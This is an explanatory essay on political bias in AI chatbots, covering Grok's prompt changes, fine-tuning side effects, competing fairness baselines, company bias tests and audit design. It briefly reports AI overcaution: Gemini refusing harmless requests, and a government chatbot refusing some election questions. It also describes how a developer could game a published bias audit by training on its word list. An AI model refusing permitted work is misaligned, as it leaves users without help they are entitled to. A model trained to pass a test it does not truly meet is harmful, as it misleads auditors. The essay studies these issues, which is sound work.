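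By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially those on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports the same. The Decoder writes only that these answers still leaned left, which would be less surprising than a move to the left.

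The counts alone are weak evidence of a general move to the right. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, tossing a coin for each would produce a split at least that uneven about 31% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation given the grouping by subject and the results from a business version of Grok, which lacked the editorial instructions and gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. Those results suggest that the public version's lean came largely from the prompt.

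In posts on 12 July, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, Musk called it "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a woke chatbot and "mechahitler". He said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control" and criticises Musk every day, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

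### What xAI intended and what it could have foreseen

xAI intended to make Grok trust the media less and make politically incorrect claims more readily. It published those instructions, and Musk announced the aim in advance. The company did not choose each resulting answer, but a move to the right on the role of government is close to what Musk had asked for.

Nothing suggests that xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and the company apologised. But it could have foreseen that a chatbot told to match the tone of posts on X would sometimes match hateful ones. In 2016, Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within a day because users baited it into racist and antisemitic statements (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Two months before the July posts, Grok's own output had cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI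 also found the faulty instructions quickly once it ran experiments, and it could have run similar experiments on its test systems before the update.

The searches for Musk's opinions seem to have surprised xAI, which described them as contrary to its policy. Grok had not been instructed to make them. They would have been hard to predict from the prompt but easy to notice in testing, because Grok displayed its searches to users and Willison reproduced one on the first attempt. The leftward move on social issues was probably unwelcome too, since it ran against Musk's stated aim, though xAI may not have known about it until the Times reported it.

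The return of old instructions on 7 July was a different kind of failure, because developers can check which prompt a product is using without understanding how language models generalise. Fortune (2025) reports that a prompt from about two months earlier had already told Grok not to defer to mainstream authority or media, so xAI was adjusting the same behaviour repeatedly. Frequent changes make it harder to know which combination of instructions is active and to test each combination before release.

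### Blame for associations that nobody chose

When a model shows an unwanted association, developers can sometimes fairly say that they did not put it there, that they could not have read all the training text, and that even experts predict side effects badly. This is a good defence against the charge that they intended the association, but they may still be responsible for it, just as a drug company can be responsible for side effects it did not want. Their responsibility then depends on whether they could have found the side effect with reasonable effort, and what they did after finding it.

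Developers can't test for every possible side effect of training, but they have good reason to test for political ones. Ye and colleagues make the first point about unexpected behaviour in general, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect shifts on subjects they didn't think to include. Nobody could reasonably have expected a developer to check whether economics data makes a model prefer turning right. But millions of people ask chatbots about politics, and journalists and researchers constantly test how chatbots respond. A company that changes how its chatbot treats economic policy or the media therefore has good reason to ask it a few hundred questions about crime, health and the environment before release.

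The developer must test the version it will release. Ye and colleagues found that, for some of their datasets, a side effect didn't recur when they trained a model on the same data again. Finding no side effect after one training run therefore doesn't guarantee that there will be none after the next.

Blame also depends on who could have known. A small firm that fine-tunes a model on 50 answers for its human resources department probably doesn't know this could change what the model writes about prisons. The company that sells the fine-tuning service knows more and has better tools. OpenAI's moderation check screens for harmful content, and it passed every dataset in the study by Graham and colleagues because none of the individual answers triggered it. A provider could ask the model a standard set of political questions before and after each customer's training and tell the customer how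 the answers changed.

A known side effect can still be hard to remove. Graham and colleagues tried a common remedy, mixing the economics answers with an equal number of everyday questions about subjects such as programming and productivity. This reduced the average shift caused by right-leaning data from −0.20 to −0.02, but the shift caused by left-leaning data fell only from +0.20 to +0.10, which is still a clear lean. The researchers think this is because GPT-4.1 already leans left, so the everyday examples do more to dilute training that pushes it right.

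## When a change is a correction and when it is a political tilt

A developer who lowers the Harbour Party's score for association with corruption from 71 to 50 is assuming that 50 is correct. That holds only if the two parties are equally corrupt or if their actual conduct shouldn't count, even though an even split looks neutral. A change is a correction if it follows a baseline that applies to all sides alike, and a political tilt if it favours one side without that justification. Nobody can tell which it is until the developer states her baseline, and she has at least six to choose from.

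### Six possible baselines

She could leave the model roughly as pretraining made it. This takes the written record as the baseline, so an association should be as strong in the model as in the text people have written. Joanna Bryson's argument about meaning offers some support, because a model that lost people's expectations for a word would be worse at interpreting what they say. But nobody wrote the text to be a fair sample of anything. Newspapers report what is unusual, and a government can fill the web with scripted articles.

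Measured facts are the obvious alternative, but they cover only what some institution has counted. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public rules for its models, includes an example in which a user asks how scores on the SAT, an American university admission test, differ by ethnicity. The correct answer gives the figures, and a refusal counts as a violation. No statistic, however, shows how closely "tax" and "theft" should be linked. Even an accurate average for a group is also a poor guide to any one person in it.

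Equal treatment requires a model to handle two groups or sides the same way when the cases are otherwise alike. In another of OpenAI's examples, Mike and Maria submit identical proofs of Pythagoras' theorem and must get the same mark. Any difference in marks must come from the names. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies the idea to politics, where the company wants opposing viewpoints to get "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Because two parties or tax plans are never identical, someone has to decide which differences matter.

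Some researchers have measured political tilt against public opinion. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models, all now long outdated, with Americans' answers to nearly 1,500 survey questions. The newer models' answers expressed approval of President Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, while polls showed much more mixed opinions. Santurkar wanted models to match the public more closely, but warned that the survey data were "not a benchmark that should be optimized". A majority can be wrong about a fact, and a chatbot used in both Sweden and the United States would have to match two different publics.

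A related standard is whether people on both sides find the answers fair. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that a prompt can make many models more neutral and that more users trust the resulting answers. But voters who believe something false may distrust a model for contradicting them.

A developer can also rely on expert judgement. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI favoured the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. Expert judgement is less useful on questions of value. Economists can estimate how much a wealth tax would raise, but they have no special authority on whether it is fair. The choice of experts may also determine the answer.

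The last option is to let users choose. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for tone and instructions that "don't change the facts" but affect how the model communicates them. This respects users and lets the company avoid a hard decision, but the developer still needs a default for users who choose nothing. Brookings, citing researchers at Stanford, also reports that people tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. And if a landlord uses a chatbot to screen tenants, the tenants have no say in its settings.

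### A migrant group in the crime news

All the figures in this example are invented. A migrant group makes up 10% of a city's residents, 8% of the people convicted of crimes there and 40% of the people named in its crime news. A chatbot writes 100 short stories about someone convicted of a crime in the city, and the criminal belongs to the group in 40 of them.

In a survey, residents guess on average that the group accounts for 25% of convictions. Criminologists find that the police stop members of the group more often than other people who behave the same way, and estimate that the group commits only 6% of crimes. Under equal treatment, a member of the group would be as likely as any other resident to be the criminal in a story, so the group's share of criminals in the stories would equal its share of residents. The last column of the table shows a second chatbot, which makes the criminal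 a member of the group in only 15 stories.

| Baseline | Right number of stories | Change for a chatbot at 40 | Change for a chatbot at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written record | 40 | none | +25 |
| Measured facts | 8 | −32 | −7 |
| Equal treatment | 10 | −30 | −5 |
| Public opinion | 25 | −15 | +10 |
| Expert judgement | 6 | −34 | −9 |
| User's own choice | whatever the user asks for | depends on the user | depends on the user |

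Whether the second chatbot's association should be strengthened or weakened depends on the baseline. It is too weak judged against the newspapers or public opinion, and too strong judged against convictions, equal treatment or the criminologists.

Facts and equal treatment give similar numbers here, but they are different standards. To compare a member of the group with any other resident, divide each side's share of convictions by its share of residents:

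(8/10) / (92/90) ≈ 0.78

Members of the group are therefore about 22% less likely than non-members to have a conviction. A developer who chose 10 in the name of fairness would make the group look slightly more criminal than the court records show. The same calculation with the newspapers' figures gives (40/10) / (60/90) = 6, so a reader who treated the news as a sample of criminals would think members were six times as likely as non-members to be criminals.

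The 40% figure accurately describes the newspapers, and a chatbot needs it to answer a question about press coverage. The error is using it to guess who commits crimes. The developer may therefore want to change the stories the chatbot writes without removing what it knows about the coverage.

These numbers don't determine how often a story about a migrant should involve a crime. If 5 in 1,000 residents have a conviction, the figure for migrants is 4 in 1,000. A chatbot that gave a conviction to 50 in 1,000 of its characters, whether migrants or not, would pass a test of equal treatment but overstate the conviction rate for both groups.

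### A disputed name and two unequal parties

The baselines may not produce a number when the question is what to call an event. Take the invented crowd that blocked a street and broke shop windows. Suppose that 70% of news reports called this a riot, most residents call it a protest, and prosecutors charged nobody with riot. A model that followed the written record would say "riot", and one that followed public opinion would say "protest". The lack of riot charges counts against "riot", though a historian might define the word differently from the prosecutors. Equal treatment requires only that the model use the same word for a similar crowd with the opposite cause. If the choice is the user's, the model can repeat the word the user typed.

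The developer can often avoid the choice by having the model describe what the crowd did. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends neutral terms over politically loaded ones where possible. But a neutral-sounding term can leave out important facts. For example, the name "June Fourth Incident" for the events at Tiananmen Square leaves out that soldiers killed people. In OpenAI's 2025 example of a good answer, the model mentions this name but first calls the events "protests and massacre".

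Two parties can also differ on something measurable. Suppose that, over ten years, courts convicted 12 of Harbour's 600 office-holders of expenses fraud and 3 of Meadow's 300. Harbour has 80% of the convictions, but it also has twice as many office-holders. Its conviction rate is 2% and Meadow's is 1%, a split of 67 to 33. The chatbot that assigned "corrupt" to Harbour 71 times out of 100 is too lenient on Harbour judged by the count of convictions, slightly too harsh judged by the rate, and much too harsh if the word should be split equally between the parties. Both the count and the rate are facts, so a developer who wants the chatbot to match the facts still has to choose between them.

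It isn't clear that the chatbot's picks should match either figure. A perfectly informed model that always chose the likelier party would pick Harbour 100 times out of 100. That is a good reason to look at how the model describes each party instead of setting targets for forced choices.

Equal treatment is ambiguous here too. Equal results would require the chatbot to ignore the convictions, while applying one rule to both parties would let it describe each according to its record, which will make Harbour look less favourable.

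### The argument that every correction is a tilt

Suppose the developer chooses the conviction figures and lowers the migrant group's number from 40 to 8. A politician who campaigns against immigration might call this a political act, whatever the figures, and argue as follows:

1. No baseline is neutral.
2. Choosing a baseline is therefore a value judgement.
3. A value judgement that helps one side is political.
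4. So a correction that helps one side is a political tilt.

Almost any change to a political association helps somebody, so the conclusion would cover nearly all corrections.

Many people accept the premise that a language model cannot be truly neutral. Brookings, which criticises the White House's demand for neutral models, calls true neutrality "an unattainable objective". It cites a Stanford study from June 2025 that gives several reasons: training data contain biases, users' messages carry political signals, and a moderate position is still a political position. The last reason is persuasive, because someone who wants to keep a tax where it is disagrees both with those who would raise it and with those who would cut it.

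That point applies to positions on disputed policies, but some associations are plainly false. Court records show that the group accounts for 8% of convictions, so a model that gives the figure as 40% is wrong, and supporters of either party who check the records have to agree. Correcting the figure doesn't require a neutral view of immigration.

The best reply is that a developer chooses which falsehoods to fix. Suppose a model has 100 false associations, 50 that hurt Harbour and 50 that hurt Meadow. If the developer fixes 45 that hurt Harbour and 5 that hurt Meadow, every change is accurate, but the model is now much more unfair to Meadow than to Harbour. This is a sound objection to selective correction. It shows that the developer must also use the baseline to decide which associations to check, but not that accuracy favours a side.

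The second premise is true but proves less than it seems to, because some value judgements are widely shared. Most Harbour and Meadow voters, for example, prefer accurate crime figures to inaccurate ones. The premise is more troubling where shared values conflict. In the SAT example, OpenAI's approved answer ends by noting that the differences reflect a complex mix of factors, including socioeconomic status and access to good education. Some readers will see this note as necessary context and others as editorial comment, and they can't settle the disagreement by checking the figures. The developer can at least check whether the model adds a similar note when it discusses any other group difference, including those that are awkward for the other side.

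The third premise is mistaken because a rule can be applied equally and still affect parties unequally. Suppose that, during a campaign, Harbour's politicians make 30 false statements about public spending and Meadow's make 10. A model that points out every false statement will correct Harbour three times as often as Meadow. If it made ten corrections for each party to look balanced, it would be tilted in Harbour's favour, because it would let 20 of Harbour's false statements stand.

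A critic can answer that people often choose rules because they know whom the rules will hurt. A rule against repeating unproven allegations about serving ministers names no party but protects whichever one is in government. If the developer introduces it in the week Harbour takes office, its neutral wording is not very reassuring. It matters whether she would keep the rule after Meadow won an election.

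The argument fails as it stands because "political" changes its meaning between the third line and the fourth. Even if every correction is political in the sense that someone made a value judgement and one side benefited, it doesn't follow that every correction favours a side without justification. But the critic is right that a developer who changes baselines from case to case can produce a tilt from changes that each look justified on their own.

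### Exchanging the sides

A developer can check a change for political tilt by asking whether she would apply the same rule if the sides were swapped. She writes the rule without naming any party or group, finds or invents a case with the positions reversed, and sees whether she accepts the result.

In the migrant example, the rule was to match the group's share of convictions. Suppose a second migrant group also makes up 10% of residents, but accounts for 15% of convictions and only 5% of the people named in crime news. The chatbot follows the newspapers and makes the criminal a member of this group in 5 stories out of 100. Under the rule, the developer should raise the number to 15.

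Many developers would hesitate to raise the second group's number. If a developer lowers the first group's number to match the convictions but refuses to raise the second group's, she isn't really using convictions as her baseline. She may believe that a chatbot should never strengthen a link between a minority and crime. That is a different rule, and a defensible one, but she would have to state it and apply it to every minority, including those whose members mostly vote for the party she dislikes.

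Opponents of the test can object that real mirror images are rare. An unfair link to crime may do little harm to a member of the majority, while a migrant may lose a flat or a job because of it. Treating the two links alike could therefore be unequal in what matters most, the harm they do. The developer can meet this objection by building the difference in harm into the rule, for example by requiring stronger evidence for associations that can do more harm. This works if people can agree on how much harm an association does, but when they disagree about that along party lines, the test only shifts the dispute to the question of harm.

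The test is better at exposing double standards than at choosing between standards, because a bad rule can also pass it. For example, a chatbot that refuses every political question treats both sides alike but helps neither. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI rejected this kind of neutrality on the ground that refusing to discuss a polarising subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

### Google's image generator

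Google's experience in February 2024 is the best-known case of a correction that went wrong. The company had added a feature to its Gemini app that created images of people. According to Brookings, the feature produced historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis, America's Founding Fathers and US senators from the 1800s, and conservatives saw them as evidence of a "woke" agenda. Google disabled the feature about three weeks after launching it. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias".

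Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people. Google has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

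Raghavan's account contains two baselines. Pictures should reflect the variety of people who use the product when the user doesn't specify the person, and they should be accurate when the user names a type of person or a historical setting. Both are reasonable, and the failure came from applying the first where the second belonged. Suppose the tuning made four in ten people in every picture non-white (an invented figure). That could be about right for dog walkers in a large city, but in a picture of the US Senate in 1850, when every member was a white man, four in ten senators would be shown inaccurately.

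Google's aim was a correction, since it had a stated baseline that could apply to everyone. The historical pictures were not a correction, because neither of Google's baselines justifies them. It is harder to decide whether they were a political tilt. One test would be to ask for pictures of the 1850 Senate and of a medieval Japanese court. The rule was crude but even if the feature would have mixed ethnicities in both, and uneven if it would have done so only for the senators. Raghavan reports no such comparison, but he writes that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of "any particular group", which suggests that some of the refusals were uneven.

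The Nazi pictures are hard to explain as a deliberate political message, because an ethnically mixed Nazi army hides the racism of the real one, and few campaigners for minorities would want that. Raghavan writes that the result "wasn't what we intended", which is plausible, but the pictures are still inaccurate.

The case also suggests that a sound baseline isn't enough to make a correction safe. The correction has to be limited to the situations where the baseline applies, and Google's tuning went beyond the limits that one of its executives later described.

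### The standards companies have adopted

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published standards for political answers, and all of them mix several baselines. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, taken from the main American parties' platforms and from cultural disputes. Each topic has five versions, which range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

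- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

The main baseline is equal treatment, meaning that the reasoning, coverage and facts in an answer should stay neutral however the user slants the question. But one-sided coverage counts as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so someone must judge which viewpoints are legitimate. OpenAI also checked the scoring with reference answers it wrote based on its Model Spec, so its own idea of objectivity is part of the standard. Even these reference answers did not score a perfect zero.

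The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst score was 0.138. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of those could show bias.

Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This could reflect a political lean in the models, but the prompts do not match exactly. One liberal prompt about the border mentions children who die seeking asylum, a claim the model may have to confirm in part to be accurate. Its conservative counterpart begins "Our country is being invaded", which most people would read as a figure of speech. Brookings also complains that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce the test and few details about how it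 developed the prompts.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current rules on 29 October 2026. Under these rules, the model should approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

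In the Princeton audit before the midterms, ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own side when it could remember earlier chats. Under the new Spec, this looks like a small fault. It could count as good service if the user's choice were the baseline and the model were free to guess it. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

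Under the 2025 version, which was more specific about objectivity, the model was to give each significant view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, though the exact wording may have changed. Acceptance and evidence conflict as baselines whenever a popular belief is false. If 60% of residents believed that the migrant group committed most of the city's crime, this view would deserve a lot of space based on its acceptance but almost none based on the evidence.

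OpenAI's 2025 rules also limited neutrality. They required the model to present the context of moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a stance, but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. The company conceded that this principle might be controversial because the model could stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong. Few people would object to treating slavery as a settled wrong, but someone has to decide which moral questions are settled, and people who regard abortion as killing would decide differently.

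Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests for the same kind of help on opposing political sides, such as an essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy and one supporting the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers to each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

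Newer models have replaced all of these, and the ranking was never very reliable. Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt and GPT-5 without one, although it had found that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. GPT-5, used as a second judge, agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human judges in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows the AI judges are consistent, but both models could make the same mistakes.

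The baseline is a fairly pure form of equal treatment, so it can penalize a model for being accurate. If the evidence for one policy is stronger, an accurate model will write two unequal essays and score lower. The city's crime figures are an extreme case, since an essay arguing that the migrant group commits 40% of crimes ought to be weaker than one arguing for 8%. Most of the test's topics are probably less clear-cut, so the problem may be small in practice. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. Unlike OpenAI, it published its prompts and scoring instructions, so others can test how much the choice of measure matters.

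Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 deals with unequal evidence by adding other baselines. Claude should be factually accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics, and should try to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Presumably it needn't do so where there is a consensus. But Anthropic doesn't specify whose consensus counts, and a consensus among criminologists can differ from one among voters.

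The constitution also states that people across the political spectrum should "rightly" see Claude as fair. The word "rightly" means that Claude has to deserve this perception, so judging whether it does requires a baseline other than public opinion. If public opinion were the standard, Claude could meet it by telling each side what it wanted to hear.

Both companies let business customers change the default. Anthropic's example is a debate-practice service, which is allowed to switch off balanced answers. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a customer instructed the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI conceded that users might not know about the instruction. Its rules were stricter for ChatGPT itself, where outside customisation must not introduce biases that stop users from forming informed opinions. A debating student who asks for one-sided arguments has chosen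 them, but user choice can't justify the answer when someone asks a shop's chatbot about affirmative action and gets the owner's opinion.

Both companies' tests examine what a model writes when someone raises a political or cultural subject, so neither directly measures associations. A request for a story about a burglar raises no such subject and has no obvious counterpart from the other side. So a chatbot could do well on both tests and still make the burglar a member of the migrant group in 40 stories out of 100.

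## What evidence could show which one a developer did

Two invented developers, Lund and Varga, each start with a copy of the chatbot that assigns "corrupt" to the Harbour Party 71 times out of 100. Lund has found that the training text contains thousands of copies of a bribery story about a Harbour minister, which a court has since ruled false. She fine-tunes her copy on accurate accounts of the case to remove the error. Varga wants Harbour to win the next election. He finds the same accounts, sees that they will help the party, and runs the same training. Both chatbots now pick Harbour 50 times out of 100 and answer every other question identically.

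Lund made a correction, because she would do the same for a false story about the Meadow Party. Varga made a tilt, because he wanted to favour one party and has no standard that he would apply to both. Their chatbots are equally accurate now, so his motive makes no difference to a voter who uses his today, but it affects what he does next. If nine more false stories turn up, four about Harbour and five about Meadow, Lund will remove all nine, while Varga will remove only the four about Harbour and his chatbot will keep repeating the rest.

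Bayes' rule shows why an auditor can't tell Lund and Varga apart after the first change. For the odds that a developer made a correction and not a tilt,

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | correction) / P(evidence | tilt)

Since the chatbots answer identically, every audit result is equally probable under either motive. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so running more probes doesn't change the odds. In practice, a tilt seldom matches a correction so exactly, and an audit usually gives some indication of the motive. To learn more, the auditor needs evidence that would probably differ between Lund and Varga.

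### What an audit can establish

An auditor who runs the same word-association audit on a model before and after a change can tell whether the change had an effect, how large it was, and whether it affected one party more than the other. Suppose the training text contained ten false stories about Harbour and ten about Meadow, and the old chatbot repeated all twenty. The new one repeats one about Harbour and nine about Meadow. If those ten were a random selection from the twenty, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 900 times.

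The asymmetry is therefore real, but it could have several explanations. Perhaps the developer wanted to help Harbour. Perhaps she acted on complaints, and only Harbour's press office had complained, so she didn't know about the stories that hurt Meadow. Or perhaps her rule was to remove stories that a court had ruled false, and most of Meadow's cases had not reached a court. A score doesn't show the developer's aim, knowledge or rule, so the auditor needs other evidence of these to choose between the explanations.

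Judging a developer's aim from a model's answers can also mislead in the opposite direction. Brookings tested Truth Search, a chatbot that runs on Perplexity's search service and is available on Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. The chatbot cited only a few outlets, all conservative, but its answers were left of centre on two political quizzes. The choice of outlets suggests a conservative aim that would be hard to guess from the quiz results.

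### Training to the word list

Even the effect is hard to measure if the developer has trained the model on the audit. Suppose a published audit asks chatbots to sort a known list of words between Harbour and Meadow. A developer can write thousands of practice prompts with those words in that format, paired with answers that divide the good and bad words evenly. Fine-tuning on these examples makes the model more likely to divide the words evenly when a prompt resembles the audit. It does little to directly shape how the model summarises a budget debate, because none of the practice prompts resembled that task. The training may have side effects on other tasks, but nothing in it makes those effects likely to be fair.

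In an invented example, the auditor has kept back a second list of words, similar in meaning to those on the first list and equally common. She collects 400 answers on each list before the training and another 400 on each after it. A score of 0 means the answers divide evenly.

| | Public list | Unseen list |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score after | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Words sorted against Harbour before | 80% | 80% |
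| Words sorted against Harbour after | 52.5% | 75% |

Here "against Harbour" means giving it a bad word or giving Meadow a good one. The developer has removed more than nine tenths of the bias measured on the public list and a sixth of the bias measured on the unseen list. If the answers are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 0.06 to 0.07. The fall of 0.10 on the unseen list could therefore be chance, but the gap of 0.45 between the two lists after training is too large to be chance.

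Both lists started at 0.60, so the unseen list wasn't simply harder. But the gap doesn't prove that the developer cheated, because someone who sincerely believed the published words were the whole problem would have produced the same scores.

A chatbot can look neutral on an obvious political question and still lean left or right on other questions. One quiz Brookings used asks people to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. Nearly every chatbot gave both parties 50 or declined to answer, but the mainstream chatbots that answered the other questions leaned left. Developers may have trained their models for this question in particular, but the models could also be following a sensible general policy of refusing to grade parties. Grok's result depended on the quiz. It had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, but it came out as an "establishment liberal" on a Pew Research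 Center quiz.

Hidden word lists and varied formats make it harder for a developer to train a model just to pass the audit. If the auditor draws words at random from a large pool and publishes only a few examples, the developer can't lower the score on the unpublished words without changing the association more widely. If the auditor also uses stories, news summaries and paired requests, the developer can't rely on the model recognising a sorting task. But running a hidden test on a company's servers reveals the words to the company, so the auditor has to replace the list after each use or run the model on her own computers.

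An auditor who keeps her word list secret could fill it with words that make one party look bad. She can guard against that suspicion by publishing a hash of the list beforehand. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and changing a single letter gives a completely different code. When she later publishes the list, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that she didn't swap the words. The hash can't show that she chose the words fairly, but readers can judge that once they see the list.

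Companies' own tests involve the same trade-off. Anthropic published the prompts for its test of even-handedness, so outsiders can repeat the test, but developers can also train models on it. Brookings says it is unclear whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests can be gamed, and recommends a shared standard that outside auditors can use.

### A rule written before the change

The best evidence of a rule is a document written before the change. Suppose Lund wrote on 1 March that she would remove any bribery story a court had ruled false, whichever party it concerned, and trained her chatbot on 1 April. She can't have adjusted the rule to fit the result of the training, but she could have adjusted it to fit the news if she already knew that the only such ruling concerned a Harbour minister.

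Varga could write ten different rules in March and reveal only the convenient one in April. Depositing a hash of each rule with an outsider shows that the rule existed by the deposit date. The outsider must also record how many hashes each developer deposited, because a rule is far more convincing if it was the only one deposited than if it was chosen from ten.

A written rule is stronger evidence that a developer is making corrections if she has also applied it to mirrored cases, where it hurts the side it helped before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer who is making corrections applies her rule in 90% of mirrored cases, and one who is tilting the model does so in 30%. Each mirrored case in which a developer applies the rule then triples the odds that she is making corrections, so three such independent cases multiply the odds by 27. Each case in which she doesn't apply it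 divides the odds by seven.

These numbers apply only if the developer doesn't know which cases the auditor will examine. If Varga knows, he can apply the rule in those cases, and the auditor can no longer use them to tell him from Lund. Changes a developer made before anyone asked are therefore better evidence than changes made during an audit.

When a US government chatbot changed how it answered political questions in autumn 2026, outsiders could see the change but not the rule behind it. The government launched the chatbot on its website America.gov on 29 September. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it at first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions and avoided comment on past elections, though it still contradicted other claims by the president.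 Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reported that some users got answers while others got refusals.

The administration may have wanted to protect the president, as some people speculated. Someone may instead have added a general rule against discussing past elections, or a cautious filter that blocked more than its designers intended. Asking the same question about elections that each party won would narrow this down. If the chatbot names the winner of the 2016 election, which Trump won, but not the winner in 2020, a general rule about past elections can't be the explanation. Showing who ordered the change and why would still require a document or a witness.

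### Training files, prompts and messages

Instructions to raters show what a developer wanted the model to learn. A guide may tell raters to mark down unproven allegations against politicians of any party, but if all twelve of its worked examples concern one party's ministers, raters may learn to be careful mainly about that party. The guide also doesn't show the raters' own politics, which can enter the model through their scores.

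Training data are harder to interpret. In experiments by Graham and colleagues, training a model on dry answers about economics shifted its answers on crime, so a file can look harmless and still have political effects. If a file did cause a political lean, that doesn't show that the developer expected it, because even machine learning researchers are poor at predicting such effects.

System prompts are short and readable, and a public version history can show when they changed. Grok's published instructions made xAI's aim fairly plain in July 2025, although the published history was incomplete. But a prompt provides no evidence about a lean that comes from training, so if Lund and Varga both published their full system prompts, readers would still learn nothing about the bribery story.

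Internal messages come closest to showing aim and knowledge. If a court ordered Varga to hand over his messages and one of them read, "This should be worth a point in the polls," that would be strong evidence of his aim. A colleague's warning to him that the training also softened the chatbot's answers about Harbour's prison policy would show that he knew about that side effect.

Such messages usually become public only after a lawsuit or an official investigation, and lawyers quote the ones that help their side. One employee's hopes aren't necessarily the company's reason for a change. A company that expects to be sued may also stop writing its reasons down, so finding no incriminating messages is weak evidence that its reasons were innocent.

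### The executive order on federal purchases

Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires a model to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, so its baseline is a mixture of measured facts and expert judgement. "Ideological neutrality" requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool, which is closer to equal treatment.

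The order fails the test of exchanging the sides because the only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Its definition of DEI includes plain inaccuracy, such as suppressing facts about race or sex, and one of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers. But the definition also includes using concepts like "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Word-association audits derive from a test of implicit attitudes, so a strict official might treat a correction based on one as ideological in itself.

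The order requires that developers not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. Read literally, this allows an unintended lean, and even a deliberate one if the developer discloses it, though the order's general demand for neutrality may still rule out both.

Under the order, vendors must be able to prove that they are open about such judgments by providing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, where possible without revealing model weights. These documents are reasonable evidence of a vendor's rule but weak evidence of its aim. For example, Varga could submit accurate versions of all of them without mentioning the election.

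In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), who directs the White House Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. His guidance keeps the order's baselines and sets a low minimum for proof. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, help for users, a way to report answers that violate the principles, and a document summarizing the model, system or data. None of these has to include a political test.

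An agency that wants more information may request system prompts, details of training and filters, and the results of bias tests, such as matched prompts on political topics. The guidance lets agencies judge when this is worthwhile. For example, it describes truthfulness as probably more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

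Hickok (2026), in an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, criticised the guidance because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is the more serious problem for detecting a tilt, because a vendor that chooses its own test can train the model on it, and the agency may see only the improved score.

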